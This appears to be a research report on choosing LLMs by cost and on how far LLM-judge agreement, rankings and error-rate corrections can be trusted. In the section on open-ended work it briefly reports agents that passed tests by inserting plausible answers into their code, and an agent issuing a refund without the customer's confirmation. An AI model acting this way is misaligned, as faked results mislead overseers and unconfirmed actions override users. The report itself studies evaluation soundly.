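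*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a 3-point limit on 542 coding tasks and also compares models by energy used per solved task. A compressed 3-billion-parameter model clearly passed. The compressed models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters narrowly missed, both with p-values of 0.051 after correction for multiple tests. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) applies the same idea in an automated search for the lowest-cost agent whose quality stays above a floor set relative to the current agent.

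### What a better candidate is worth

None of these methods can tell the shop how large a difference it should ignore. That depends on what a failure costs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything into dollars. Leaving aside the value of waiting time, which they also include, the expected cost of a request is

price + failure rate × loss per failure

It follows that the better candidate is worth its price only if

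gap in success rate × loss per failure > difference in price

For the shop, taking the measured rates as true, the expected costs per request are as follows.

| Loss per failure | Large model (92%, $0.50) | Small model (88%, $0.20) | Cheaper overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Small |
| $7.50 | $1.10 | $1.10 | Equal |
| $10 | $1.30 | $1.40 | Large |
| $100 | $8.50 | $12.20 | Large |

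The rule also gives the width of the indifference zone, which is the price difference divided by the loss per failure. If each failure loses the shop $10, it should ignore gaps of up to 3 points. If each failure loses it $100, it should ignore only gaps below 0.3 points, so a standard limit of 3 points would be ten times too wide.

Shipping the cheapest candidate whenever a statistical test finds no difference risks shipping a less accurate one. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared 34 runs of coding agents on the same 48 software problems. The most accurate run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few problems, only very large differences can be significant. Even if one agent solves every problem the other solves, it must solve at least six more, a gap of 12.5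 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

On the measured figures, the expensive agent costs $2.85 more per problem, so it pays for itself if an unsolved problem costs more than about $20, which is probably less than an hour of a developer's time. The leader's score is probably somewhat inflated, because the best of 34 results usually reflects some luck. But if an unsolved problem costs $100, a true gap of 3 points would be enough to justify the expensive agent. A team that called the two agents a tie and shipped the cheap one could easily lose money. Srinivasan and Menzies warn that failing to find a difference does not show that two agents are equally good, and they treat the cheap agent only as worth testing further.

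Zellinger and Thomson go further and conclude that companies should usually use the most powerful model available, because errors in meaningful work tend to cost far more than the model does. On difficult maths questions, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than one cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake. For medical diagnosis, they calculate that each error costs about $333 in malpractice payments, not counting the harm to patients.

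The highest price doesn't guarantee the best results, though. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for only one benchmark. On the other eight, a cheaper run was at least as accurate. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and another $171, with accuracy only two points apart. Asking models to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

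Other cases require a trade-off between score and cost. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A team can use the cost rule to choose between them once it knows how much a failed analysis costs.

The rule can also favour a cheap candidate when the test is small. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) cites an experiment on 100 hard coding problems. A small Qwen model, working in a loop of planning and correction, scored 93.0 for $5.76, and a single call to Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4 for $61.11. Allowing for chance, the small model could still be about 5 points worse. Even then, it would be the better choice unless a failure cost more than $11, because it saves $0.55 per problem. Bennett also limits waiting time in his own test, because savings on the model are worth little if users give up before it answers.

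Teams also have to measure costs accurately. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated published costs from the logs and found one that was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted some text twice. Old price lists caused other errors. The choice of test tasks also affects cost, since the hardest software problems cost 69% more per attempt than those of medium difficulty. Tasks that nearly all agents fail or nearly all agents pass do little to distinguish between agents. Leaving these tasks out makes comparing accuracy more efficient, but can make an agent look about 20% cheaper than it is.

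### Keeping the cost of testing down

Repeated runs can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent once on eight benchmarks at about $800. At that rate, running each of ten agents ten times would cost about $80,000.

A team can save money with successive halving. It gives every candidate a small testing budget, drops the worse half and divides the next part of the budget among the rest, repeating this until one candidate is left. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with their 34 coding runs. Testing everything cost $5,400. Successive halving needed $354 to have an 80% chance of choosing an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. That target is easy to meet when so many agents are statistically indistinguishable, and the simulation assumed that the team knew the cost of each task in advance. With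 a quarter of the full budget, the method found the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, but its choice was on average 1.4 points less accurate.

Whether to pay for more runs depends on how much the candidate will be used. If a failed refund costs the shop $10 and the 4-point gap is real, choosing the small model wastes $0.10 per request, or $10,000 over 100,000 requests. Another 200 runs of each candidate would cost $140. For a tool that handles a few hundred requests a year, the shop should pick the candidate with the lower expected cost without paying for more runs.

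### Open-ended work and rare failures

A team can use this approach only where it can write a test. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that the right answer changes as the sources change. A program can check a company's quarterly revenue but not whether the analysis makes sense. Anthropic recommends using an LLM judge for the analysis and checking it frequently against experts, so the first three views apply there.

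Even refunds are only partly testable. In Anthropic's example of a refund agent, code checks that the refund went through and a judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a task in *τ-bench* even if it issued a refund without asking the customer to confirm it. Rabanser and colleagues used an LLM to find such violations in the conversations. Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. Kapoor and colleagues caught some inserting plausible answers directly into their code.

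The other limit is that it takes many runs to show that a failure is rare. If an agent completes n runs without a certain failure, the 95% upper bound on that failure's rate is about 3/n. To show that the refund assistant pays the wrong person less than once in 1,000 requests, the shop needs about 3,000 runs without that mistake, which would cost $1,500 with the large model. To show that it happens less than once in 100,000 requests, the shop would need about 300,000 runs, which would cost $150,000.

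Such failures can also account for most of the loss in the cost rule. Suppose most failures cost the shop $10 but one in 100 costs $2,000. The average loss per failure is then about $30, but if 100 test runs produced a dozen failures, probably none would be an expensive one. A success rate also counts both kinds of failure equally. Kapoor and colleagues note that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details.

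Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement, so that no amount of accuracy or savings can make up for failing it. They suggest that an organisation require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it promotes an agent. For the most expensive mistakes, a limit in the payment software is more dependable than any number of test runs. If the software blocks refunds above $100, the shop doesn't have to estimate how often either candidate would try to issue one.

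## Does high agreement mean correct rankings?

A judge with a high agreement rate can, in principle, put models in the wrong order, however many answers it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Their result supports critics of the view that a judge may decide which candidate is better if it agrees with people often enough. These critics argue that an agreement rate counts a judge's mistakes without recording which candidate they help.

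### How large a gap an agreement rate can guarantee

A judge that agrees with ground truth on a share r of each model's answers is wrong on the other 1 − r. These errors usually cancel in part, because passing a bad answer raises a model's score and rejecting a good one lowers it. In the worst case, all the errors go in the same direction and the score is off by the full 1 − r. If two models' scores are off by that much in opposite directions, the gap between them is off by 2(1 − r), which is the third view's formula for a judge that decides every case. The judge is therefore guaranteed to rank the two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

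| Agreement rate on each model | Largest error in one score | Gap needed to guarantee the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20 points | 40 points |
| 85% | 15 points | 30 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 2 points |

At 85% agreement, the judge's scores could put refund assistant B 30 points ahead of A even if B is no better. Since leading models often differ by only a few points, Dorner and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing a correct ranking would require more than 99% agreement on every model.

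The bound describes the worst case, and real judges rarely spread their mistakes that unevenly across candidates. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every candidate, any J above zero gives the right order once the sample is large enough. Whether the ranking is correct therefore depends on how evenly the mistakes are spread, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

### How a judge can rank better models lower

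A judge's mistakes can fall very unevenly across candidates when they are better than the judge. For example, a judge might mark each model's answers to a set of yes/no questions by comparing them with its own. The judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and models X and Y answer all of those and some others correctly.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 85% | 95% |
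| Model and judge both right, marked right | 80% | 80% |
| Model right and judge wrong, marked wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Model and judge both wrong, marked right | 15% | 5% |
| Judge's score | 95% | 85% |

Y loses marks for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, while X gains marks for repeating the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that this scoring reverses the whole ranking for any set of models that are right wherever the judge is right. The score of each such model equals the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate, so a better model always gets a lower score. Real models don't meet that condition exactly, but the paper cites earlier research in which better classifiers mostly did.

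The agreement rate is 80% for both models, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Youden's J does, if the team measures it on these two models. The judge passes every wrong answer from X and Y, so its specificity is zero and its J is −0.06 for X and −0.16 for Y. But the same judge would have a J of 0.50 on a weaker model that gets 60% of the questions right, if the judge also gets all of those questions right. A team that checked its judge on last year's weaker models could therefore easily miss the problem.

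Dorner and colleagues illustrated the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using models that are now outdated. GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, served as the answer key. The candidates included Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it, created by correcting enough of its wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 or 10 points. In a more realistic test, the researchers used Llama-3 70B's answers (79% accuracy) as the key to rank the ten best models on HELM, a public leaderboard, as of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

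These experiments put judges at a greater disadvantage than ordinary use does. Llama-3 was one of the ten models it ranked, and it got full marks because it was marked against its own answers. Neither judge also read the answers it marked, whereas a judge that reads a worked solution may recognise it as correct even if it could not have solved the problem itself.

### Picking the best answer to one prompt

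Agreement can also mislead when a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt, because its scores may show which prompts received good answers without showing which answer to each prompt is best. Here are the scores for two answers to each of two refund questions.

| | Expert score | Judge score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question, answer 1 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy question, answer 2 | 80 | 90 |
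| Hard question, answer 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Hard question, answer 2 | 30 | 40 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg compared overall and within-prompt correlation on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from closely related Llama assistants, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept. The within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, was only 0.27.

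The difference arises because most of the variation was between prompts: 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Only the remaining 26% and 19% concerned differences between answers to the same prompt. The contribution of those differences to the overall correlation is

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

So about 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had received good answers, which is no help in choosing between them.

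Landesberg's main measure of success is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Suppose random picks have an average quality of 0.70, the best answers 0.90 and the judge's picks 0.75. The judge has gained 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, so recovery is 25%. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

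In a simple model with normally distributed scores and no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so the expected recovery would be 27%. But GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairwise comparisons. When answers tie for the top score, the choice among them is random, which probably explains part of the shortfall from 27%.

The reference scores came from an earlier project, and Landesberg treats them as a proxy for true quality. A separate test needed no proxy because it used 512 maths problems whose answers were known to be right or wrong. Recovery on that test was 30%, so doubtful labels don't fully explain the judge's weak performance.

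### What improved the choice

Better judges helped most. Landesberg compared five on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

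The share of the possible gain that a judge recovers stays close to its within-prompt correlation throughout. Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, because that corresponds to recovering roughly half of the possible gain. All five judges are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly, instead of scoring each one, had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it cut GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 nearly always picked one answer, and 78.5% of those picks were right, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect.

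The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared every answer with every other.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with all six comparisons | Text processed with comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times as much |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times as much |

A looser analysis of the larger data set had suggested the opposite, with comparisons raising best-of-four recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons. The strict test is better designed but very small. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 80% in the strict test, compared with 21% in the main experiment. This large difference suggests that recovery depends heavily on the prompts and reference labels, so a team shouldn't use either figure to estimate its own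 judge's recovery.

Agreement between judges also depends on the criterion. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges assessed six candidate answers to each of 300 situations. When they scored answers separately, the correlation between them within a situation was 0.36 on the study's main criteria and 0.59 on general quality. On the main criteria, the correlation was 0.71 for direct comparisons, so a team would need only 1.6 comparisons per answer to reach a reliability of 0.8, compared with about seven separate scores.

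Recalibrating the scores made almost no difference to the choice. Landesberg applied isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, to all five judges. It improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. Such a curve can't move a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one, and tied answers stay tied. Adding answer length to the correction broke ties, which raised recovery by 2.6 points, but it also made the judge's preferences between two answers less accurate.

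A team can also send some prompts to a better judge. Having the first judge give a range for each score, then sending on the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges, captured 26% of the possible improvement over sending prompts at random. Sending on the quarter where the top two scores were closest captured only 5%, because the top scores were nearly always tied.

### How easy comparisons inflate the result

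Landesberg also added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main experiment. The judge itself did not change.

| | Four similar answers | With the unhelpful answer added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Right when judge and reference both had a preference | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

When the judge expressed a preference between a normal answer and the unhelpful one, it was right 98.2% of the time. These easy cases hid its weakness on similar answers. A judge can therefore score very well on a public benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones, yet be little help to a team choosing among four drafts from the same model. A 24-prompt pilot of that use had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of 2%. The 2% is very uncertain with so few prompts, but it is a reason to test a judge on the kind of answers it will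 choose from.

### Why a weak judge can still rank whole systems

A system ranking averages thousands of verdicts, so individual mistakes matter much less than they do in a choice between two answers. For example, a judge that passes 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones has a J of only 0.20. Given one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, it picks the good one 60% of the time if it breaks ties at random, and judging other prompts doesn't improve that choice.

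The same judge, though hardly better than a coin flip on single answers, can reliably rank two systems whose answers are good 55% and 45% of the time if it grades enough of them. It passes 51% of the better system's answers and 49% of the other's. With about 3,400 graded answers from each, the better system comes out ahead 95% of the time.

This works only if the judge treats both systems alike, because averaging removes random mistakes but not bias towards one system. The argument therefore depends on evidence about how real judges treat different systems.

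Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this on a large scale. They had 48 judges score answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult instructions, then compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The judges were ten language models, each with four ways of giving a verdict, and eight reward models, which are models trained to output a quality score. The researchers measured the match with Kendall's tau:

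tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half the pairs are in the wrong order. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.83, so about one pair in 12 was in the wrong order. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well. Judges that did better on single answers in RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems.

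The judges' rankings differed from the human ranking partly because the judges favoured some systems over others. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B, and many put it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Judges that exaggerated the differences between strong and weak systems produced better ones (0.55), perhaps because a wider gap is easier to detect. The human voters had seen different prompts from the judges, which may explain some of the mismatch.

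### Rankings against an answer key

Human votes measure preference, which is not the same as correctness. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, therefore compared judges' rankings with accuracy on five benchmarks that have answer keys. Hardt had also worked on the ranking-reversal proof. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers to a question without the key and chose the one it was more confident was correct. The Bradley-Terry model then turned all the wins and losses into a strength θ for each model, such that

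chance that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(θj − θi))

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 12 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

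gpt-oss-20b was the worst model on SimpleQA, where it could answer only 4.9% of the questions, but its comparisons still put 80% of the pairs in the right order. It got 11 of the 55 pairs wrong with comparisons and 21 wrong when it marked each answer right or wrong separately. Comparisons did better than separate marking for three of the four weak judges tested on this benchmark. The two methods did about equally well with o3, which could answer 59.3% of the questions.

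This is good evidence against assuming that a judge weaker than the candidates will reverse their order. A judge comparing two answers evidently uses more than its own idea of the right one, but some of what it uses is unrelated to correctness. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the more accurate model still tended to win in those comparisons. Remeli and Hardt found that one reason was repetition after the final answer, which is more common in less accurate models. When they added repetition to one of two answers, the chance that o3 preferred it fell from 65% to 29%. The effect disappeared when only one of the answers was correct.

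Repetition helps the ranking only while weaker models repeat themselves more. A developer could remove the repetition from a poor model's answers and win more comparisons without making the model more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons, and they leave open whether their result extends to tasks without a right answer.

### When the candidates are close

When an LLM judge ranks systems correctly, some of those systems usually differ widely in quality. Remeli and Hardt removed models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, although they report that this affected the results only slightly. Two versions of the same assistant may differ by less than one point.

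*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, over a broad range of models, the best setups it tested had a rank correlation above 0.90 with Chatbot Arena. Agreement with the human order fell sharply when the study counted only pairs with similar human ratings, leaving out those too close for the human votes to separate. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that researchers usually validate judges in a setting very different from model development, where the systems are close in capability.

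The newest test is also the least favourable to judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one human vote. Before collecting the main results, they registered a prediction that the judges would agree poorly with single votes but still rank the systems well, with a median tau above 0.8. The actual median was 0.67.

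| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau | System pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Two judges with a kappa of 0.30 or less ranked the systems almost as people did, so a low kappa doesn't rule out a good ranking. Some of the disagreement probably arises because one user's vote is a noisy measure of quality. However, the judges with higher kappas produced better rankings. Agreement may be a more useful guide when a team measures it on the systems it wants to rank, as here, than when it comes from a general benchmark, but five judges are too few to establish that.

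Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker judges reliable. People had a clear preference in 23 of the system pairs, and Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced it in 22 of them with only 25 verdicts per pair. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Favouritism again seems to contribute. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

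Adding a second judge from another company helped only with Luna. It removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left just 8 of the 23 comparisons with any conclusion. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help because each made one mistake, and it was the same one.

Han and Kim caution that the votes measure what users liked in 2025. The larger Claude models may have given more weight to correctness than the voters did. If so, their rankings could be better than their tau suggests. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may be a poor measure of the model at its best.

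### Scores or comparisons for ranking systems

The best way for a judge to give its verdicts seems to depend on how strong the judge is. Gao and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of judge calls, separate scores ranked systems slightly better when the judge was strong, while win-or-lose comparisons did considerably better when it was weak. The SimpleQA results fit this pattern.

Gera and colleagues seem to contradict it, because numerical and verbal scores beat comparisons for nearly all their judges. But they compared every system with one old GPT-4 model on a five-step scale, and Gao and colleagues found that five-step comparisons almost always did worse than a simple choice between two answers. So the disagreement may come more from the scale than from comparison itself.

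### Which measurement each decision needs

An agreement rate is a reasonable way to discard hopeless judges, but each kind of decision needs a measurement of its own.

| Decision | What to measure | Test material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank several systems | Kendall's tau against a ground-truth ranking | Systems about as close in quality as those to be ranked |
| Replace one assistant with another | The judge's average error on each assistant separately | Labelled answers from both assistants |
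| Pick the best of several answers | Recovery, within-prompt correlation and the share of ties | Several labelled answers per prompt from the model in use |

For the refund shop, 80% agreement would guarantee the correct ranking only if the assistants were more than 40 points apart, but B leads by 4 points. The shop needs to know whether the judge overrates B more than it overrates A.

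## Does a measured reliability hold for new candidates and new judge versions?

A team measures a judge's error rates on answers that experts have already labelled, then applies those rates to answers from a new candidate. Reusing the rates makes calibration cheap, because the team doesn't have to pay experts again for every new model or prompt. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on the new candidate's answers.

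The refund shop measured a specificity of 0.70 and used it for both assistants, which gave corrected scores of 66.7% for A and 73.3% for B. Suppose experts later label some of B's answers and find that the judge rejects only 55% of the bad ones. Its sensitivity is still 0.90, so its J on B's answers is 0.45, and B's corrected score becomes

(0.74 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.45 = 64.4%

B is now about two points behind A, and the shop would have replaced the better assistant with the worse one.

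### A shared correction that picked the wrong model

Fiedler shows that this can happen with real models. The candidates, two small open-weight models called Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the maths and biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Qwen represented the model already in use and had labels for a third of the questions. Gemma 3 was the challenger and had no labels, so both scores had to be corrected using each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers.

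The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The separate correction uses each model's own error rates and twice as many labels as the shared correction. PPI++ adjusts a labelled average using the judge's other verdicts. It also uses labels from both models, but on half as many questions, so it needs no more labels than the shared correction.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate correction | PPI++ |
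| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

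In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both intervals are far from zero, so a team would have been confident in the wrong choice. Gemma 3 was also behind on the raw scores, but by much less.

Most of the problem came from sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts. Each judge accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Self-preference can't explain the gap, since the Gemma judge also underrated the Gemma model. The set-up may have contributed, because the judges assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the ground truth seems to have been whether the final answer matched the key. A model that reached the right answer with too little reasoning would then be marked wrong. A judge that sees the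 final answer might treat the two models more evenly.

PPI++ did best overall. It correctly found no clear difference in maths and picked the right model in biology. But it overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology by about ten points, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value. When a judge is weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, and the labelled third of the biology questions probably happened to favour Gemma 3.

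### The difference in J as a warning sign

Before a team trusts a shared correction, Fiedler suggests checking whether J is high enough on each model and whether it differs between models.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
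| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3, and Mistral Large's verdicts on it were almost uninformative. In maths, both intervals include zero, which looked favourable, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind when the two models were practically level.

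The maths result follows from how the correction handles a mismatch. If a challenger's true rate is x, and a team corrects its score with error rates from another model, the score is off by

[x × (own sensitivity − shared sensitivity) − (1 − x) × (own specificity − shared specificity)] / shared J

For refund assistant B, the formula gives an error of −0.356 × (0.55 − 0.70) / 0.60 = 8.9 points, which equals the gap between 73.3% and 64.4%. Dividing by J magnifies the mismatch, so with a shared J of 0.30, the same 15-point difference in specificity would put B's score off by 17.8 points. For Gemma 3 in biology with Mistral Large, the formula gives an error of −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual error of −52.

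The formula also shows that the warning sign, a difference in J, can miss a large error. Suppose the refund judge is more lenient with B, passing 95% of B's good answers and 35% of its bad ones, instead of 90% and 30%. J is still 0.60 for both assistants, but the shared correction overrates B by 0.05 / 0.60 = 8.3 points, more than B's whole lead. J stays the same because the rise in sensitivity cancels the fall in specificity, even though both changes raise B's score.

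In Fiedler's results for engineering questions, Mistral Large was somewhat more likely to accept Gemma 3's correct answers than Qwen's, and clearly more likely to accept Gemma 3's wrong answers. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in specificity, −0.25 to −0.07, would have shown that the judge's error rates differed between the two candidates. So would the interval for the difference in sensitivity in the maths test with Mistral Large. Fiedler's checklist includes sensitivity and specificity as well as J, and a team should compare each of them between the candidates.

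Favourable raw scores are no better as evidence that a judge is reliable. On law questions, the judge passed about 70% of each model's answers when only about a third were right. The two overestimates happened to cancel, so Mistral Large's raw scores gave a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6.

In simulations with a true gap of five points and a J of 0.30 on the model in use, the shared correction became less accurate as the difference in J grew. When the difference reached 0.30, its estimates were further from the truth than the raw scores were.

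### Why no formula avoids the problem

It might seem that the shop could keep its old labels and switch to PPI++. Fiedler proves that this changes nothing. PPI++ starts from the average label on the calibration set and adds λ times the difference between B's pass rate and the pass rate on that set. If the error rates are the same for both, a difference in pass rates is J times the difference in true quality, so the estimate is right only if λ = 1/J. On the shop's original set of 100 good and 100 bad answers, where the judge passed 60%, this gives

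50% + (74% − 60%) / 0.60 = 73.3%

which is the result of the shared correction again. The advantage of PPI++ comes from labels on the candidate's own answers. In Fiedler's test, splitting the same number of labels between the two models worked better than spending them all on the model in use.

### When old labels carry over

Reusing a measured reliability is easiest to justify when only the mix of good and bad answers has changed, because the shared correction needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues point out that this suits teams, which collect calibration sets in advance and keep them fixed while new answers arrive in batches of varying quality.

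This argument assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that teams use the same judge and prompt for both sets of answers. That seems reasonable for next month's answers from assistant A, but it is a weaker reason to trust the error rates on assistant B, whose mistakes may be of a different kind. Lee and colleagues also discuss letting the error rates depend on features such as length or style. A team whose judge is lenient with long answers could then measure its error rates separately for short and long ones, but this helps only with differences the team has thought of.

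The best empirical support for reusing a judge's measured reliability across models comes from Jain and colleagues, who had expert labels for programming feedback from six models. They had 14 language models each judge the feedback from all 14, which produced 196 pass rates. They then estimated the true quality of each model's feedback and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge by finding the 42 values that best explained these pass rates. The expert labels kept the estimates close to known values.

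Without any labelled models, the method's largest error in estimating a model's quality was 15.8 points. With one labelled model, it matched the best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did and had a largest error of 2.8 points. With five labelled models, the error on the remaining one fell to 1.2 points.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. With five of the six models labelled, only one is left to test, so 1.2 is an average of single errors, while 2.8 is the worst of several. The six models were also very similar, with five of them producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments and the sixth 86.5%. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The experiment therefore shows that old labels can help with a similar new model, but not that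 they would work for an unusual one. Jain and colleagues call stable error rates "a strong assumption" and note that a judge's ability to catch a bad answer may depend on which model wrote it.

A judge's stated confidence can also become unreliable when the type of task changes, which matters for a team that lets the judge decide only the cases it is confident about. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 judges state how likely each answer was to be correct, using answers from eight areas, including maths, code and summaries. They adjusted the judges' confidence using labels from one area and tested the result in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, area and answering model.

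An adjustment fitted on the old area did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for one fitted on 16 labels from the new area. The two adjustments used slightly different formulas, which may explain part of the gap. The difference in accuracy between the two areas hardly predicted whether an adjustment fitted on the old area would work in the new one. So even if an assistant succeeds about as often on a new task, a team can't assume that a confidence threshold is safe there.

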